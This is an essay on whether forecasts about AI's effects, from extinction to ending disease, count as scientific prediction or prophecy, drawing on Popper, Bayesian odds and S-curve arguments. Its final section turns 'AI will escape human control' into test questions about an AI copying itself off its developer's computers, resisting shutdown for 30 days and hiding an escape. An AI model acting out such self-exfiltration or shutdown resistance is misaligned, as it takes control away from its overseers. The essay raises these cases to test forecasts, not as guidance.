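# Prophecy and science in forecasts about AI's future effects

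## Forecasts that AI will ruin or rescue humanity, and the terms for judging them

Forecasts about the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) range from human extinction to the end of disease, poverty and compulsory work. Many come from the people who build the systems, and politicians have acted on them. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps toward global governance of AI and gave the developers' own warnings as his reason, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). People disagree about whether such claims are true and about what sort of claims they are. A forecast, strictly speaking, gives a probability or a range, a date, and a way to check it afterwards. A prophecy says that something will happen, and either attaches no conditions or provides no agreed way to show that it was wrong.

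Six claims made between 2023 and 2026, three of catastrophe and three of rescue, show how much the wording varies.

### The warnings

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied on 8 September that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity. Hubinger put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". His forecast therefore gives an event (extinction), a probability (above 10%) and a deadline (September 2036). According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he argued that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable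 than people, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is happening faster than the company expected. He thought the risk from present models was low. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain how the deaths would come about.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week and had once run its alignment research, made a different kind of claim, a conditional prediction. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". The prediction has no date, and it would remain untested if nobody built superintelligence or if somebody solved alignment first. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) nevertheless quotes him alongside Hubinger as though the two were saying much the same thing.

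The best known of the warnings is a recommendation rather than a prediction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so it cannot turn out to be true or false. The brevity was deliberate. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the severest risks seriously. Yet the headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) already put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Less than two weeks later,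 Guterres told the world that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, presenting a recommendation about priorities as an expert assessment of the odds.

### The promises

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 an interviewer on the American television programme 60 Minutes asked him whether AI could end all disease. He answered, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) reports his reasoning that designing a single drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He acknowledged that this sounded incredible, but said that predicting protein structures once had too, and AlphaFold had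 since mapped 200 million of them in a year.

In that answer, Hassabis indicates his confidence only with "maybe," and by saying "I don't see why not" he puts the burden of proof on doubters. Ten months later, he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases, as Lichtenberg reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (2026). The second forecast is for a smaller achievement at a later date, but neither is definite enough to show whether he had changed his mind.

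Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the climate claim in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of 23 September 2024. He wrote that triumphs such as "fixing the climate", establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics will eventually become commonplace. He did not qualify this prediction or give a date beyond "eventually", but he did give a rough date for the technology. Superintelligence may be possible "in a few thousand days", as Morris quoted him in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (2024). Three thousand days from the essay would be December 2032 and five thousand would be June 2038, and Altman added that it might take longer. His evidence, as The Decoder relays it, is that deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, "got predictably better with scale". This is a reason to expect better AI, but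 the step from better AI to a repaired climate rests on a remark about what near-limitless intelligence and abundant energy will make possible.

In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI developer xAI, predicted that in 10 to 20 years "work will be optional", and guessed that money would eventually stop being relevant, assuming that AI and robotics keep improving. Economists whom Rogelberg interviewed for *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (2025) had doubts. One of them, Ioana Marinescu, accepted full automation as the eventual outcome but doubted the timetable. Two months later, in a conversation at Davos transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Musk reasoned that the output of a robot economy is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and said he expects more robots than people. The equation is true by definition, so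 it can't support a forecast without estimates of how many robots there will be, how productive they will be, and when. In the same conversation Musk said "I don't know what's going to happen in 10 years", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction. He closed by recommending, for the sake of quality of life, that people err towards being "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right", which may be good advice for living but not for forecasting, where the aim is to be right.

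These speakers do not divide neatly into two camps. Hassabis and Altman both signed the extinction statement, and Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. Fisher and Severini group such optimists and pessimists together as "transformationalists", people who believe AI will soon remake society but disagree about whether that will be good. Anyone who is lenient about the evidence for one version of that belief, hopeful or fearful, has probably been lenient about the other.

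### What a probability of extinction means

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash is instead a frequency, calculated by counting flights and crashes. Human extinction has no such frequency because there is only one human species and it has not died out. Degrees of belief are usually explained through betting. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should regard odds of nine to one against it as fair. Extinction is a poor subject for a bet, though, because anyone who bet on it and won could not collect.

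Degrees of belief are legitimate, and people have to act on them whenever they face something new. But they reflect the believer as well as the world. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, a figure of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", whereas outsiders hear it as if a safety engineer had announced that one flight in ten will crash. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" and added in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

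These figures are nicknamed p(doom), which is also the title of Harford's column. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Because "comparable" is vague, two people's figures may not refer to the same outcome. News reports list Hinton's 10 to 20%, Musk's 20% and the 25% of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, together as if they did. But Hinton was speaking of extinction, while Amodei was speaking of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Critics can also get a forecast's date wrong. Eight days after Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked it as a prediction about 2030, six years earlier than the deadline Hubinger had given.

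Shendruk's main complaint is that extinction through AI has no base rate. A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Estimates of the chance of rain tomorrow and the risk of a plane crash, by contrast, both rest on long records. The objection is correct but incomplete, because a forecaster can always find some reference class, and the problem then is that there are too many to choose from. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies roughly a one in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade. Hubinger's figure is ten thousand times higher. Someone who shares his worry would reply that mammals are the wrong class, since no mammal has ever built a rival more intelligent than itself. Past records cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about which records to use.

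When a forecaster has made many predictions, readers can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match what then happens. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. A single forecast cannot show this. If humanity is still here in September 2036, that will not refute Hubinger's forecast, since by his own figure survival could have been almost nine times as likely as extinction.

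The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years keeping such records. He found that many expert commentators spoke too vaguely for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, and then wait. Harford notes that this is not fully satisfactory for predictions that everyone will die. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate measured records on short-range questions, mostly political and economic. Researchers now also ask them about AI, hoping that skill at judging elections or currency crises carries over to events without precedent, though it might not.

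### Capability and impact

Hassabis made two kinds of forecast in his 60 Minutes interview. His prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in five to ten years is a capability forecast, a claim about what AI systems will be able to do. He also predicted that disease might end within a decade or so, which is an impact forecast, a claim about what AI will change in the world. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* describes AGI as computers with human-level cognitive abilities. Fisher and Severini use the term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, though they admit that they have no very precise definition in mind. Others define it differently, but the AGI prediction is a capability forecast under any of these definitions.

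Forecasts of capability and forecasts of impact need different evidence. A researcher can test a capability by giving a system a task and looking at the result. An impact also depends on laboratories, hospitals, regulators, prices and what people choose to do. An expert on neural networks may know no more about these than anyone else. The difference matters for Hassabis's forecasts, which, counted from April 2025, put AGI between 2030 and 2035 and the possible end of disease by about 2035. If AGI came at the late end of that range, meeting the date for disease would require either ending it almost at once or ending it with something short of AGI.

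The warnings have the same structure. Hubinger's extinction estimate is an impact forecast that depends on a capability forecast, namely that self-improving AI will reach superintelligence. Two people could both put the chance of extinction at 10% for very different reasons. One might think superintelligence is likely within the decade and usually survivable, while the other thinks it is unlikely and nearly always fatal.

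A number alone does not turn a statement about impact into a forecast. At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis suggested that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster (McDowell 2026). Impact could mean output per head, length of life or the share of people working in factories, and each would give a different answer. A condition can also make a forecast impossible to disprove. Hassabis told Wired, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that "if everything goes well" there should be an era of "radical abundance". If abundance failed to appear, that would be proof that not everything had gone well. Christiano's condition is better because people could in principle agree beforehand on what robust alignment would look like, although so far they have not.

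### The charge of prophecy

Critics have accused both optimists and pessimists of "prophecy", or something close to it. Among optimists, the usual target is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google. Kurzweil holds that a law of accelerating progress has operated since the Big Bang and will lead human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, an event he calls the Singularity and also "our destiny". Fisher and Severini list half a dozen writers who accuse him of leaving science for religious argument. They also identify the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner. Adams extended the growth curve of coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

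Shendruk criticizes the pessimists by calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adding that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and been wrong every time. The first criticism deserves an answer. The second is weaker than it looks because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so survivors will find only failed ones whether the danger is large or small.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has been on both sides of this argument. In January 2022 the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported claims that AI could overtake the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by mid-century. In his reply, *Superintelligence*, Bengio wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall for decades, as physics has over the unification of its forces, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as AI did with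 deep learning. He thought people should be more wary of such predictions the more exact they seemed, and asked why the forecasters did not name the day, like Nostradamus.

Sixteen months after the La Presse article, Bengio signed the extinction statement. His emphasis had clearly changed, since the harms he named in the article were killer drones, biased decisions and people misusing powerful tools, and he did not mention human extinction. It is less clear that he contradicted himself. In the article he was already confident that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, though far from certain that these could be wildly more intelligent, and he argued that not knowing the speed of progress was a reason to regulate at once. He had objected to dates, and the statement he signed contains none. His objection counts equally against Hubinger's "within the next decade" and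 Hassabis's "within the next decade or so".

Neither man's technical standing exempts him from this problem. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about AI's long-run effects mostly disagree about history and how technology changes societies, and that detailed knowledge of today's systems cannot settle the matter. They cite Hinton, who attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". If they are right, the Nobel Prizes and job titles attached to these claims are weak evidence of how likely the claims are to come true. What must a claim about AI's effects contain, and what evidence must support it, for it to count as a scientific forecast? Would any of these six qualify?

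## Popper's distinction between scientific prediction and prophecy

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher of science, made the best-known attempt to separate scientific prediction from prophecy. He was criticizing Marxism, which he had briefly believed in as a teenager. He made his case in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) and in a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", which he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Historicism was his name for the belief that history follows laws of development towards a fixed end, and that social scientists should find those laws and use them to foretell what comes next.

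### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper began by distinguishing two forms of statement. A conditional prediction has the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", while an unconditional prophecy has the form "Y will take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions. A chemist can predict what will happen if somebody mixes two substances at a given temperature, without predicting whether anybody will mix them.

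Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses centuries ahead. Popper explained that they do this by combining conditional predictions with a factual statement. Using the laws of motion, they can calculate where bodies with given masses, positions and speeds will be at a later time if nothing disturbs them. They then add the statement that the Sun, Earth and Moon meet those conditions, which lets them date the eclipse. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space shields it from outside influence and its motions repeat. Popper thought such systems were rare in nature and that modern society was certainly not one of them, so the ability to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that revolutions can be predicted too.

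Popper called eclipse predictions "unconditional scientific prophecies", so he did not always use "prophecy" as an insult. He objected to unconditional claims that were not derived from laws and a description of present conditions. This standard is stricter than requiring a date and a way to check the claim. Hubinger's extinction estimate has a deadline, but he did not derive it that way, and Hassabis did not derive his prediction about the end of disease that way either. Christiano's warning about superintelligence without robust alignment is conditional, but a conditional claim can still lack a tested law connecting the condition to the outcome.

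Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if somebody deduced it from the theory. Otherwise it shows only that somebody guessed right. Leonardo da Vinci was sure that people would one day fly, but the invention of the aeroplane did not confirm any theory of his. Jordan also criticized the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, who said that Marxists could foresee the direction of social change but not its timing, since they did not know its "velocity". Jordan thought that predicting the direction was futile unless Bukharin also took account of whatever might push the other way. Altman's promise that AI will "eventually" fix the climate has the same weakness.

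### Laws and trends

A scientific law covers every case of some kind, everywhere, and so rules some things out. The law of conservation of energy, for example, implies that nobody will find a perpetual motion machine. A trend is a fact about what has happened in one place over one period. It depends on conditions, and when those change it can slow, stop or reverse. Jordan gives the example of a demographer who projects a population forward by assuming that the causes of births and deaths will stay much the same. That assumption is fairly safe for a few years, but over longer periods, causes that the demographer left out or didn't know about begin to matter.

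Popper thought that historicists habitually mistook trends for laws, and that this habit, together with "the intuitive observation of trends such as technical progress", had inspired their central doctrines. He also thought that even a careful observer could not find a law of development in history. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he argued that scientists must test a proposed law on new instances, and a unique process offers none. Someone who watches one caterpillar, however closely, cannot learn from it that it will turn into a butterfly. People know that it will because they have seen many caterpillars, but they can observe only one human history.

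A trend is still useful to someone who can state what it depends on, because they can turn it into a conditional prediction. For example, if spending on computers keeps growing at a given rate and electricity does not run short, then a certain amount of computing power will be available in five years. These conditions are hard to know. *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences* (1993) draws a related distinction between "governing" and "phenomenal" regularities. It classes social regularities as phenomenal, which roughly means they are surface patterns that underlying mechanisms produce and explain. A person who extends a curve of technical progress should therefore be able to say what has been driving it and why that will last.

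### The growth of knowledge

Popper at first claimed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the 1957 book he went much further and announced that "for strictly logical reasons" nobody can predict the future course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
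2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Suppose that on Monday a chemist scientifically predicts everything a laboratory will discover on Tuesday, including the molecule, what it does and why it works. The chemist must then have good grounds on Monday for believing all of this. But that means the chemist has already made the discovery, so the laboratory has nothing left to discover on Tuesday. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. If he was right, even a very capable AI could not predict its own discoveries. It might predict what slower human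 researchers would find, but only by making the same discoveries before them.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not have allowed for what people later learned about farming and birth control. The claim that ingenuity will always rescue people from grim predictions is also a prediction about future knowledge. Anyone who accepts Popper's argument should therefore be equally suspicious of confident claims that alignment researchers will fail and confident claims that they will succeed.

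Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they can't know the right answers to questions whose right answers they don't know. This is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, logic does not show that there will be any surprises. Past experience makes surprises overwhelmingly likely, but that is an inference from past cases to future ones, which is awkward for Popper because he denied that science relies on such inferences. His conclusion is probably still right, but he was wrong to claim that he had reached it by pure logic.

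Even if step 2 is right, it covers less than Popper needed. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, sees no inherent problem in predicting that a discovery will be made, though people cannot know its content. Mises Wire points out that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* describes predicting future innovations in goods and services as "fundamentally impossible". That is plausible for the details of innovations, but the television example shows that it is not plausible for their general kind.

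So there is no contradiction in predicting the date of a discovery, though there may well be no good evidence for the date. Rescher's general rule is that the more informative a forecast is, the less secure it is. One can be completely sure that a tree is between an inch and a hundred yards tall, but much less sure that it is about 25 feet. Like the first estimate of the tree, "AI will help to find some new drugs" is safe but tells people little. "AI will end all disease by 2035" would tell people much more if true, but it is less secure.

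Popper's logical argument also does not rule out predicting the rate of discovery. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, in fields including computer chips, agriculture and cancer research. A person can calculate such a figure and extend it without knowing what the next discovery will be, though the result is only a trend.

The effects of a discovery are harder to predict because they often depend on its content. Sometimes, however, a description of what an invention does is enough. If a machine performs clerical work reliably at a tenth of a clerk's wage, employers will probably hire fewer clerks, however the machine works. *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* offers supply and demand as a case where people successfully predict one another's behaviour even though knowledge keeps growing. Popper allowed such predictions,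 and McDonough notes that he exempted economic theories that predict certain developments under certain conditions.

The argument therefore applies to some impact forecasts much more than others. It is weak against a forecast about clerks but strong against a forecast that all disease will end, because ending all disease would require many separate discoveries and the forecast assumes that every disease has a cure. Forecasts of extinction are somewhere in between, since the danger depends on how people end up building superintelligence and on what they know by then about controlling it.

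Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim adds to scientific knowledge only if it withstands tests of predictive success. If he is right, and if unforeseeable inventions determine how a society develops over a century, then a social-scientific theory of that society's next century cannot pass those tests and is not yet scientific knowledge, though it may be true.

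### Three supposed laws of progress

Henry Adams, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil each claimed to know where technological progress as a whole is heading. Adams clearly made the mistake Popper described, treating a trend as a law. In 1904 he generalized a trend from the coal industry into a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied this law to human thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as bodies in motion, though he had no comparable measurements of it. To his credit, he gave a deadline, 2025, but progress was still finite when it passed.

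In 1983, Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life beyond recognition. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought this outcome more certain than the technical process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". This is acceptable under Rescher's distinction, since Vinge was predicting that something would happen, not how. But someone who can't describe the process needs another reason to expect the result. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge offered three: technological progress constantly accelerates, machines that are intelligent enough will set off an explosion of further intelligence, and people will do anything to get there first.

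The third of these, about competition, contains a reasonable conditional prediction that can be compared with behavior in earlier arms races. If governments and companies expect superintelligence to give them a decisive advantage, they will race to build it. This does not mean that any of them will succeed. Success would be inevitable only if no treaty, war, shortage or scientific obstacle could stop all the competitors, and society, unlike the solar system, is not isolated from such things.

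Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the most elaborate of the three. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he claims that each one builds on those before it and rises more steeply, so the series as a whole grows exponentially. His model was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He extends the pattern to the whole history of the universe, and forward to a time when intelligence will "saturate" it.

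The instances in this succession all come from a single history, each depends on the last, and Kurzweil chose which milestones to plot. This makes them a poor substitute for the many instances on which Popper wanted a law to be tested, although a defender could say they meet his requirement. The theory is also easy to protect, because if progress flattens, a believer can say that one technology has matured and the next is about to take off. The main limit on this reply is Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, the mid-2040s, which deserves more attention than the curve.

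His most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis thinks that what looks like endless exponential growth is the middle of one large S-curve. The mathematics shows why they cannot easily settle this. A standard S-curve is

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which growth reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. The proportional growth rate at any moment is k(1 − x/L). When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth is still at 99% of its initial rate, and at a tenth of the ceiling it is at 90%. An exponential curve grows at the constant rate k. With noisy data from the early part of the curve, nobody can tell the two apart, or work out where the ceiling is. Kurzweil more or less concedes this. He says that he and Modis merely disagree about how long the levelling off will take.

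Modis's own record shows that choosing the more cautious curve doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72% of people. Fisher and Severini, writing in early 2025, put American use at about 92% and still rising. Modis had described his estimate as notional, but this was an easy case because a percentage cannot exceed 100. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for technology in general, or whether there is one.

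### A disagreement about history

Modis and Kurzweil both try to predict the future from a very long curve, but they expect different results. Fisher and Severini therefore divide both believers and doubters into "strong" and "weak" groups. "Strong" transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think technology is bound to transform humanity. Fisher and Severini also put Altman in this group, citing his belief in "Moore's Law for everything" and in a future that is "unstoppable". "Weak" transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the transformation is likely. Bostrom made it conditional on present technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Modis is a "weak" sceptic, willing to make long-range predictions but expecting a different result. "Strong" sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think nobody can usefully make such predictions.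 The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose doubts are similar, limited his own analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

By Popper's standard, Bostrom's version is a clear improvement on Vinge's, but Fisher and Severini suspect that it is less independent than it looks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in the more recent survey only 31% of the people invited replied. If many of those who answered already believed in the Singularity, Bostrom's estimate repeated Kurzweil's opinion in the form of a percentage. This is a fair worry, although Fisher and Severini don't show how many respondents held that belief.

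They argue that the dispute is about history more than technology, and they base this on three questions. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognize it. The second is how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and on the basis of how much history. The third is whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate, which they describe as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks. If innovations multiply faster than the obstacles to further innovation, the result is something like the Singularity, but progress stalls if the obstacles multiply faster.

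The argument against inevitability is persuasive, because no amount of expertise in neural networks could show that a trend will continue indefinitely through every war, recession and change of government. But the claim that the available answers to all three questions are beyond scientific proof goes too far. Over a few years, researchers can measure whether AI systems are improving faster or slower than before, and they can look for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of training data. Such measurements can show that some people's five-year forecasts were wrong, but they can't show what the next century will be like, so the argument from history is strongest against the longest forecasts.

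### Objections to Popper

Some philosophical objections to Popper's account of science affect how it applies to AI. His central idea was falsifiability, which counts a theory as scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. Imre Lakatos replied that scientists rarely give up a major theory because of one bad observation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle then found Neptune. Lakatos argued that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the atmosphere or a hidden asteroid belt. Hilary Putnam added that a prediction usually depends on other general assumptions besides the theory, so when it fails, nobody can be sure whether the theory or one of those assumptions was wrong.

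The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper eventually accepted much of this. He allowed scientists to repair a theory after a failed prediction, but not if the only purpose of the repair was to save it. This rule is useful for judging AI forecasts. Suppose superintelligence has not arrived after Altman's "few thousand days", and he blames a shortage of chips. He might be right, but the explanation would be an excuse unless it led to a new prediction beyond a later date, such as that progress will speed up by a certain amount once supply recovers.

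Probabilities cause a different problem, because no outcome strictly contradicts a forecast of 10%, or of 90%. Popper knew this, and proposed that scientists agree to treat a hypothesis as refuted when it makes the observed results extremely improbable. This rule works when there are many cases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, and 20 of them happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of at least 20 happening would be less than one in ten million, so we can reasonably conclude that they were wrong. The rule does not help with a single forecast such as Hubinger's, and falsifiability in Popper's original sense is too crude to show why a set of forecasts and a single one differ.

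Epidemiologists project the course of epidemics, and climate scientists project temperatures for 2100, although neither diseases nor the climate are isolated from human behaviour. Most of these projections are the kind Popper recommended, because they are conditional. Climate scientists do not claim to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit. They say that if its concentration doubles, the planet will eventually warm by about 3°C, with a range of uncertainty, and they base this on physics tested elsewhere. An epidemiologist says how many people will fall ill if each patient infects two others and nobody changes their behaviour. No comparable theory yet connects the capabilities of AI systems to human deaths.

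Popper does seem wrong to treat society as a single system that is either stable enough to predict or not. The people who will be 60 in 2056 are already about 30, so barring a catastrophe, demographers can estimate their number quite well, though not who will govern them or what work they will do. Some features of society change slowly and for reasons that people understand. A forecaster should have to show that the feature being forecast is one of these.

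The most general objection comes from Bayesians, who think of evidence as raising or lowering the probability of a hypothesis by degrees. Popper, as Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, describes, wanted science to use deductive inference alone and denied that evidence supports theories inductively. A Bayesian instead compares how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence:

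new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true).

Einstein's theory predicted a bending of starlight that Newtonian physics made very improbable, so when Arthur Eddington observed it in 1919, the likelihood ratio was large and the odds shifted strongly in the theory's favor. This Bayesian account captures what Popper admired about risky predictions without requiring a sharp line between science and everything else. A Bayesian can also judge a forecast such as Hubinger's less harshly, calling it weakly supported rather than prophecy.

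However, Bayesian reasoning does not necessarily favour Kurzweil either. Endless exponential growth and an S-curve whose ceiling is still far off both make the growth seen so far about equally probable, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Someone who started at four to one in favour of Kurzweil and someone who started at four to one against would both keep roughly the same odds, and more data of the same kind would not bring them together. They need evidence about something on which the two hypotheses make different predictions, and asking for that is very close to asking for a test.

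### Whether "AI will never do X" is also a prophecy

Sceptics make unconditional claims too. "AI will never do X" is better in one respect than "AI will one day do X", because a single counterexample would refute it. It has the form of a law, namely that no AI system does X at any time. No observation could refute the "one day" claim, because AI might still do X later.

But a claim can be easy to refute and still have little support. Someone who says "never" is predicting that no future discovery will make X possible, which is a claim about all future knowledge. Distinguished scientists have been badly wrong about this. Rescher quotes Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who thought it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap.

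A prediction that something will never happen is justified when it follows from something well established. For example, nobody will ever write a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist. Fisher and Severini describe the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn as arguing that intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, in which case no machine will ever have it. The conclusion would follow if this were an established law, but it is a contested position in philosophy. It is also hard to test, because a machine might do everything sceptics had once named as a sign of intelligence, and they could still reply that it was not really intelligent. Their claim would then be about the meaning of a word, and no behaviour could count against it.

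Boden's position avoids this, because saying that nobody has good grounds for predicting X is different from predicting that X will not happen, and it requires no knowledge of future discoveries. A sceptic who wants to go further and claim that X will never happen can name in advance the performance that would prove them wrong.

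## Turning a claim about AI into one that can prove wrong

A sceptic who names the performance that would refute "AI will never do X" has written part of the claim's resolution criteria. These are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. A checkable forecast needs an event, a date, a measure, a source for judging the outcome, and a probability. "There is a 70% chance that the Met Office will record at least a millimetre of rain at Heathrow on 14 March 2027" has all five. Hubinger's extinction estimate has an event, a date and a probability, but if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. Hassabis's hope that AI might end all disease has a rough date but little else on the list.

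Small details of the criteria can dominate a forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus asked when a single AI system would manage a mixture of verbal tests and game playing. In May 2022 the laboratory DeepMind announced Gato, one network that could do both. David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, explained in a reply to Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine those skills. His forecast had depended as much on what researchers would find interesting as on what machines could do. Gato removed the doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

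### Two claims rewritten

"AI will solve climate change" is a stronger relative of Altman's promise about "fixing the climate". In 2025 people emitted about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Somebody who wanted to test the claim could ask:

1. Will these emissions be below 19 billion tonnes in 2035, according to the estimate that the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, publishes in 2036?
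2. Will the air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii contain less carbon dioxide on average in 2045 than in 2040, according to the US government's measurements (or, if the observatory has closed, its global average)?
3. Will at least ten of fifteen energy economists, whom believers and doubters choose together in 2027, judge in 2036 that emissions in 2035 would have been at least a tenth higher without AI?

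Whoever makes the claim has to supply the probabilities. An enthusiast might say 20%, 50% and 80%, and a doubter 1%, 10% and 15%.

The test includes economists because emissions could halve without AI's help, through cheap solar panels or a depression. But the economists would be giving an opinion about a world without AI, which nobody can observe. The questions also leave out most of what "solve" means. Even if emissions stopped, the planet would stay warmer for centuries, and none of the questions covers floods, crops or people who have to move. Someone who had 2080 in mind could still be right if all three answers were "no", so the person who made the claim should agree to the questions before anyone uses them as a test.

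"AI will escape human control" is harder to rewrite. One attempt would be:

1. By the end of 2028, will an AI developer or a government testing body report that an AI system copied itself, without anyone's instruction, to computers outside its developer's control and ran there for at least a week?
2. By the end of 2030, will an AI system keep running for 30 days after its operator first tries to shut it down, in the opinion of at least two of three judges appointed in 2027?
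3. By the end of 2035, will an official inquiry find that an AI system acting against its operator's instructions caused at least 1,000 deaths?

The answer to the copying question would be "no" if an AI escaped and hid successfully, or if its developer kept quiet about the escape. So the question works best for clumsy escapes, which are less dangerous. The list also omits a slow route to losing control, in which people willingly hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. And Christiano warned of a permanent loss, which nobody could confirm by any particular date. People could still regain control after three "yes" answers, or lose it in 2036 after three "no" answers.

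In both cases, only questions about neighbouring events remain, but they are still worth asking. Two people who disagree about the large claim may give the same answers about events before 2035. They would then at least know that nothing in the next nine years will settle their argument.

### 2047 or 2116

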